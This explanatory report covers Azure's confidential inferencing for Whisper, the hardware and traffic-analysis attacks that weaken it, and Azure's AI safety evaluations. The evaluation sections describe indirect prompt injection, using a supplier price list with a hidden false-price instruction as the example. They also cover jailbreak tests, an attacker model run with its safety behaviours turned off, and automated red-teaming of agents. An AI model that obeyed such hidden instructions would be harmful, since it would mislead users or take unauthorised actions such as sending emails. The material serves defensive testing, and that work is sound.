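The value of correction depends on how many ungrounded statements a model produces, and published rates vary widely. In 2023 the AI company Vectara found rates between 3% and 27%, depending on the model, according to Euronews. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* reports that 24% to 65% of answers contained hallucinations in the company's test of pharmaceutical RAG applications. On SimpleQA, two OpenAI models gave false answers to 26% and 75% of the questions.

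These figures measure different things. Vectara's leaderboard counts summaries that contain claims the source text doesn't support, while SimpleQA tests whether answers are true. Longer answers also have more chances to contain an error. The OpenAI and Vectara figures predate the leading models of late 2026, so they don't show how often those models hallucinate.

Measured hallucination rates can also depend on a fallible detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that Vectara's leaderboard uses the company's own detection model, HHEM-2.1-Open, to identify hallucinations in summaries. In the test by Emery and colleagues, HHEM-2.1-Open had an accuracy of 75%, slightly below Azure's. If a model hallucinates in only a few per cent of its summaries, a detector that errs this often could easily report more false alarms than real hallucinations.

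## What do confidential inferencing and the evaluation tools let customers check?

Confidential inferencing lets a customer check which software can read its data. The evaluations let a developer estimate how often an application gives unacceptable answers, but neither feature can show that a particular answer is true.

### One recording's path through Azure

Cloud companies have long encrypted data in storage and on the network, but a model normally processes unencrypted data. An administrator of the machine, or an intruder with the same access, may be able to read that data while the model runs. Confidential inferencing is meant to prevent this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose memory and code are isolated from the rest of the machine and its administrators. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, explained the design in Microsoft's *Azure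 AI Confidential Inferencing* (2024).

Suppose a hospital wants Whisper to transcribe a doctor's dictated notes. It runs a small program called a proxy on its own network, for which Microsoft provides sample code. The recording then travels as follows:

1. The proxy asks Azure's key management service for a public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with this key, but only a machine with the matching private key can decrypt it. The service also sends evidence of how it generated the key and which policy controls the private key's release. The proxy checks this evidence before it sends any audio.
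2. The proxy encrypts the recording with Oblivious HTTP, a standard for keeping a request's content separate from its sender's identity.
3. Azure's load balancers, which distribute requests among many machines, pass the encrypted recording to a confidential virtual machine with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100.
4. The virtual machine proves what software it runs by attestation, which means signed evidence from the hardware. The AMD processor signs a measurement of the software that started the machine, and Azure's attestation service turns the evidence into a token. The H100 signs a separate report, which software inside the virtual machine checks before using it.
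5. The key management service compares the token with the release policy. If they match, it sends the private key in a form that only this virtual machine can unlock.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the recording, Whisper transcribes it, and the encrypted transcript goes back to the proxy. The service keeps neither the recording nor the transcript.

An ordinary secure web connection would expose the audio at the load balancer, where the connection ends. Within the virtual machine, the data stays encrypted in main memory and on the link between the CPU and the H100 GPU. The H100 holds the data unencrypted in its own memory, behind hardware barriers meant to block even privileged users.

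Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing Preview* describes what each part of the system can see:

| Part of the system | Recording and transcript | Sender |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's proxy | Readable | Can identify the doctor |
| Azure's load balancers | Encrypted | See the proxy's address |
| Gateway inside the TEE | Readable | Sees only the relay that passed on the request |

The proxy can log in to Azure with a token for the whole hospital, so Microsoft can bill the hospital without learning which doctor sent the recording.

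### The public ledger

Attestation identifies software by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. A matching hash proves which version is running, but that version could still contain code that copies recordings. Customers therefore need a way to find out what each version does.

Microsoft records every version of the software and every key-release policy in a ledger that it can add to but not delete from. A virtual machine must present a receipt from the ledger to obtain the private key, so an unregistered version can't decrypt anything.

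Microsoft may change the software at any time without customers' approval, as long as it registers the change beforehand. Waiting for every customer to approve would delay urgent security fixes. The same registered code and policies then apply to all customers, which makes it hard to give one customer, such as a hospital, a malicious version unnoticed. Auditors can also trace a false entry in the register to whoever at Microsoft signed it.

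The ledger lets people find a harmful version but doesn't stop it from running. The hospital is protected only if somebody examines the entries, which may happen after the version has handled recordings.

Russinovich concedes that outsiders can't inspect the proprietary inference code that some OpenAI models use. For those models, Microsoft may have to rely on restrictions around the code, such as limited network and disk access, to show that it doesn't leak data. He also concedes that some information must leave the protected environment or remain there for a while. For example, the billing system needs the size of each transcript, and the service keeps some temporary data to run faster. Microsoft was still researching the risks.

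Microsoft has since developed both ideas further. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*, a set of 2026 conference slides by Russinovich, presents Microsoft Signing Transparency, a ledger for the code of Microsoft's confidential services. The slides also describe a "Virtual Data Diode", a network restriction that customers can verify by attestation. It is meant to stop data from leaving even if an attacker has taken over the service, so it could make code that customers cannot inspect less of a problem.

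### What the guarantee leaves open

Attestation proves that the expected model ran in the expected place, but the model's output can still be wrong. If a doctor says "fifteen milligrams" and Whisper transcribes this as "fifty", every check still succeeds.

The guarantee also doesn't cover people and programs with legitimate access. Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) acknowledges that confidential hardware alone doesn't exclude authorised applications or a customer's own administrators. In the hospital's case, anyone who controls the proxy can read the notes.

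The guarantee also depends on the hardware. Microsoft says in *Shrinking the trusted computing base for sensitive cloud workloads* (2026) that SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for virtual machines, holds "within AMD's documented threat model", meaning against the kinds of attack AMD designed it to resist. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around such protections, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, cites published attacks on AMD's virtual machine protection going back to 2018.

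*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. The key that signs attestation reports derives from this secret, so an attacker who had it could probably forge a report and make an unsafe machine look safe. Azure introduced SEV-SNP on Milan, the third generation of EPYC, according to HPCwire's *Microsoft Closes Confidential Computing Loop with AMD's Milan Chip* (2022). The Whisper service was designed for the fourth generation, so the attack doesn't show that the service is vulnerable.

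The other attack, TEE.fail, involves physically probing a server's memory connections. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, it extracts a key used for attestation on Intel's equivalent technology and weakens a defence in AMD's. Few outsiders could get close enough to an Azure server to try this, but the cloud operator could, and confidential inferencing is supposed to make trust in the operator unnecessary. A hospital worried about hackers or a curious administrator therefore gains more from the service than one that distrusts Microsoft as a whole.

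Encrypted traffic can also reveal something about its content. *Whisper Leak* (2025), which is unrelated to the Whisper model, shows that the sizes and timing of encrypted packets can reveal the topic of a chatbot conversation. *NetEcho* (2025) examines seven common ways of deploying chatbots and tries to recover the conversations themselves. Both papers study answers that arrive piece by piece as the model writes them. A transcript returned in one piece would give an observer much less to analyze, although the size of the encrypted recording might still suggest how long the doctor spoke.

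### Still a preview after two years

At launch, Microsoft offered confidential inferencing as a limited preview for customers who signed up, according to its *New Responsible AI Features for Building Trustworthy AI*. Microsoft warned that transcription would take longer than with standard Whisper but didn't say by how much. Russinovich still labelled the service a preview in the 2026 slides. *Azure offerings*, Microsoft's current list of its confidential computing products, includes the service but doesn't give its status.

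The service may not last much longer. Microsoft will retire Azure's Whisper model on 15 December 2026 and lists no replacement, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027*. Applications that call a retired model receive an error, as Digital Matters' *Transcription Model Retirement Dates for Captioning* (2026) explains. The schedule that KBY Technologies reproduces has no separate entry for the confidential version, so it isn't clear whether that version will be retired too. Azure offers newer transcription models, including Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5*, which has been in public preview since 3 December 2026. But Whisper is the only hosted model that Microsoft lists with confidential inferencing.

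In 2024 Russinovich planned to extend the service to more models and to add confidential versions of RAG and fine-tuning. Microsoft's newest step, announced on 17 November 2026, is instead a technology preview on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin hardware in which customers control the whole software stack. Microsoft designed a demonstration around a model with 397 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. This approach could eventually protect far larger models than Whisper, but customers would have to secure the software themselves, which a ready-made service was supposed to spare them.

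### Testing an application before release

Developers run the evaluations before release, whereas groundedness detection checks answers while people use the application. Several evaluations existed before the Trustworthy AI announcement. In March 2024, *Introducing AI-assisted Risk and Safety evaluations in Azure AI Foundry* (Minsoo, 2024) presented tests for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content and for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. Developers could already have a model grade answers for groundedness, relevance and fluency.

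According to Microsoft, the September release added four things, all in public preview:

- a test for indirect prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in a document that the application reads;
- a test for protected text;
- four scores (ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR and GLEU) that compare an answer with a reference answer;
- a generator of ordinary test questions.

The new scores are a weak measure of quality because they mostly count shared words and phrases. "The interest rate is 5%" shares four of its five words with "The interest rate is 4.5%", so it would score fairly well despite getting the rate wrong.

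Developers can write their own test prompts or have a model generate them. For ordinary questions, the generator writes questions and answers from a text the developer supplies, such as a product manual. For safety tests, Microsoft combines prompt templates with details of particular risks, and a language model plays a hostile user. Microsoft's *Generate synthetic and simulated data for evaluation* describes this model as GPT-4 with its safety behaviours turned off. Developers can run up to 1,384 simulations for single questions and 306 for protected material, and the default is three.

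The simulator tests whether an application follows hidden instructions by placing an attack in the material the application retrieves. A supplier's price list might contain a sentence telling the application to quote a false price, and the application fails if it quotes that price. Microsoft's test also covers instructions to break into systems or to access or change data without permission.

The jailbreak test compares answers to two sets of hostile prompts produced by the simulator, one without a jailbreak and one with a known jailbreak added to each prompt. The jailbreak defect rate is the percentage of cases in which the added jailbreak led to a more severe answer.

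### What does a 6% defect rate mean?

A second model grades the answers. According to Microsoft's transparency note for the safety evaluations, both the attacker and the grader are versions of GPT-4o. For harmful content, the grader produces a severity score from 0 to 7 and a written explanation for each answer. An answer fails if it scores above the threshold, which is 3 by default according to Microsoft's current documentation. Other tests, including those for hidden instructions and protected material, return only a pass or a fail.

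The defect rate is the number of failures divided by the number of answers tested. If 12 of 200 answers fail, the rate is 6%. A different set of 200 prompts would probably give a slightly different result, and the Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured defect rate (0.06), n is the number of answers (200) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 3.5% to 10%. If the developer then changes the application and only 6 of 200 answers fail, the measured rate has halved. But the new interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

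The interval assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the developer cares about. If the defect rate on hostile prompts is 6%, the share of ordinary customers who will receive a harmful answer is probably much lower, since few of them try to provoke the application.

The interval also assumes that the grader is right. If 7 of the 12 failures were false alarms and the grader had missed one real defect, the true count would be 6, or 3%, which is below the original interval. Testing more answers wouldn't correct this error.

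### Do the graders agree with people?

Microsoft compared its automated grader with human labellers on 500 English texts for each of the four kinds of harmful content, plus 500 examples involving images. It counted how often the two gave the same severity level and how often they came within one or two levels. Microsoft published no percentages, but it reported high agreement for sexual and self-harm content and lower agreement for violence and for hateful or unfair content.

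Even a high rate of approximate agreement could hide important differences. If a person rates an answer 2 and the grader rates it 4, they agree within two levels, but at the default threshold the person would pass the answer and the grader would fail it. Microsoft also acknowledges that agreement would look better if most examples were harmless and therefore easy to label.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The guidelines for the people and the grader differed, most of all for hateful content, so some disagreements may not be grader errors. All the texts were in English, and none was a longer conversation. The simulator can produce hostile prompts in seven other languages, including German and Japanese, but the comparison did not test how well the grader judges answers in those languages.

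Microsoft says the hate test also covers only certain groups defined by gender, race, ethnicity and nationality, and none defined by disability, sexuality or religion. An application could therefore get a low defect rate while producing abuse against groups the test doesn't cover. Microsoft recommends that people review the results and that developers continue to test their applications by hand. A developer with 200 graded answers, 12 of them failures, could start with little effort by checking all the failures and a sample of the passes.

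### From chatbots to agents

Microsoft made the evaluation software and its quality tests generally available after its Ignite conference in 2024 and reported that the quality graders' scores had come to match human judgments more closely. In April 2025 it added tests for agents, for security flaws in generated code and for unsupported claims about a person's emotions or characteristics (Microsoft, 2025).

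The AI Red Teaming Agent, which automates attacks on models and agents, gained features in public preview in November 2025. According to Microsoft (2025), it can use more than 20 attack strategies, including prompt injection.

Microsoft's 2026 documentation lists two further tests for agents as previews. One checks whether an agent takes actions that its developer has prohibited, and the other checks whether it leaks sensitive information. The test for hidden instructions, introduced in September 2024, still supports only models, so developers would need to test agents for this in another way. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction can do more damage than a chatbot, because it may be able to send emails or change files.
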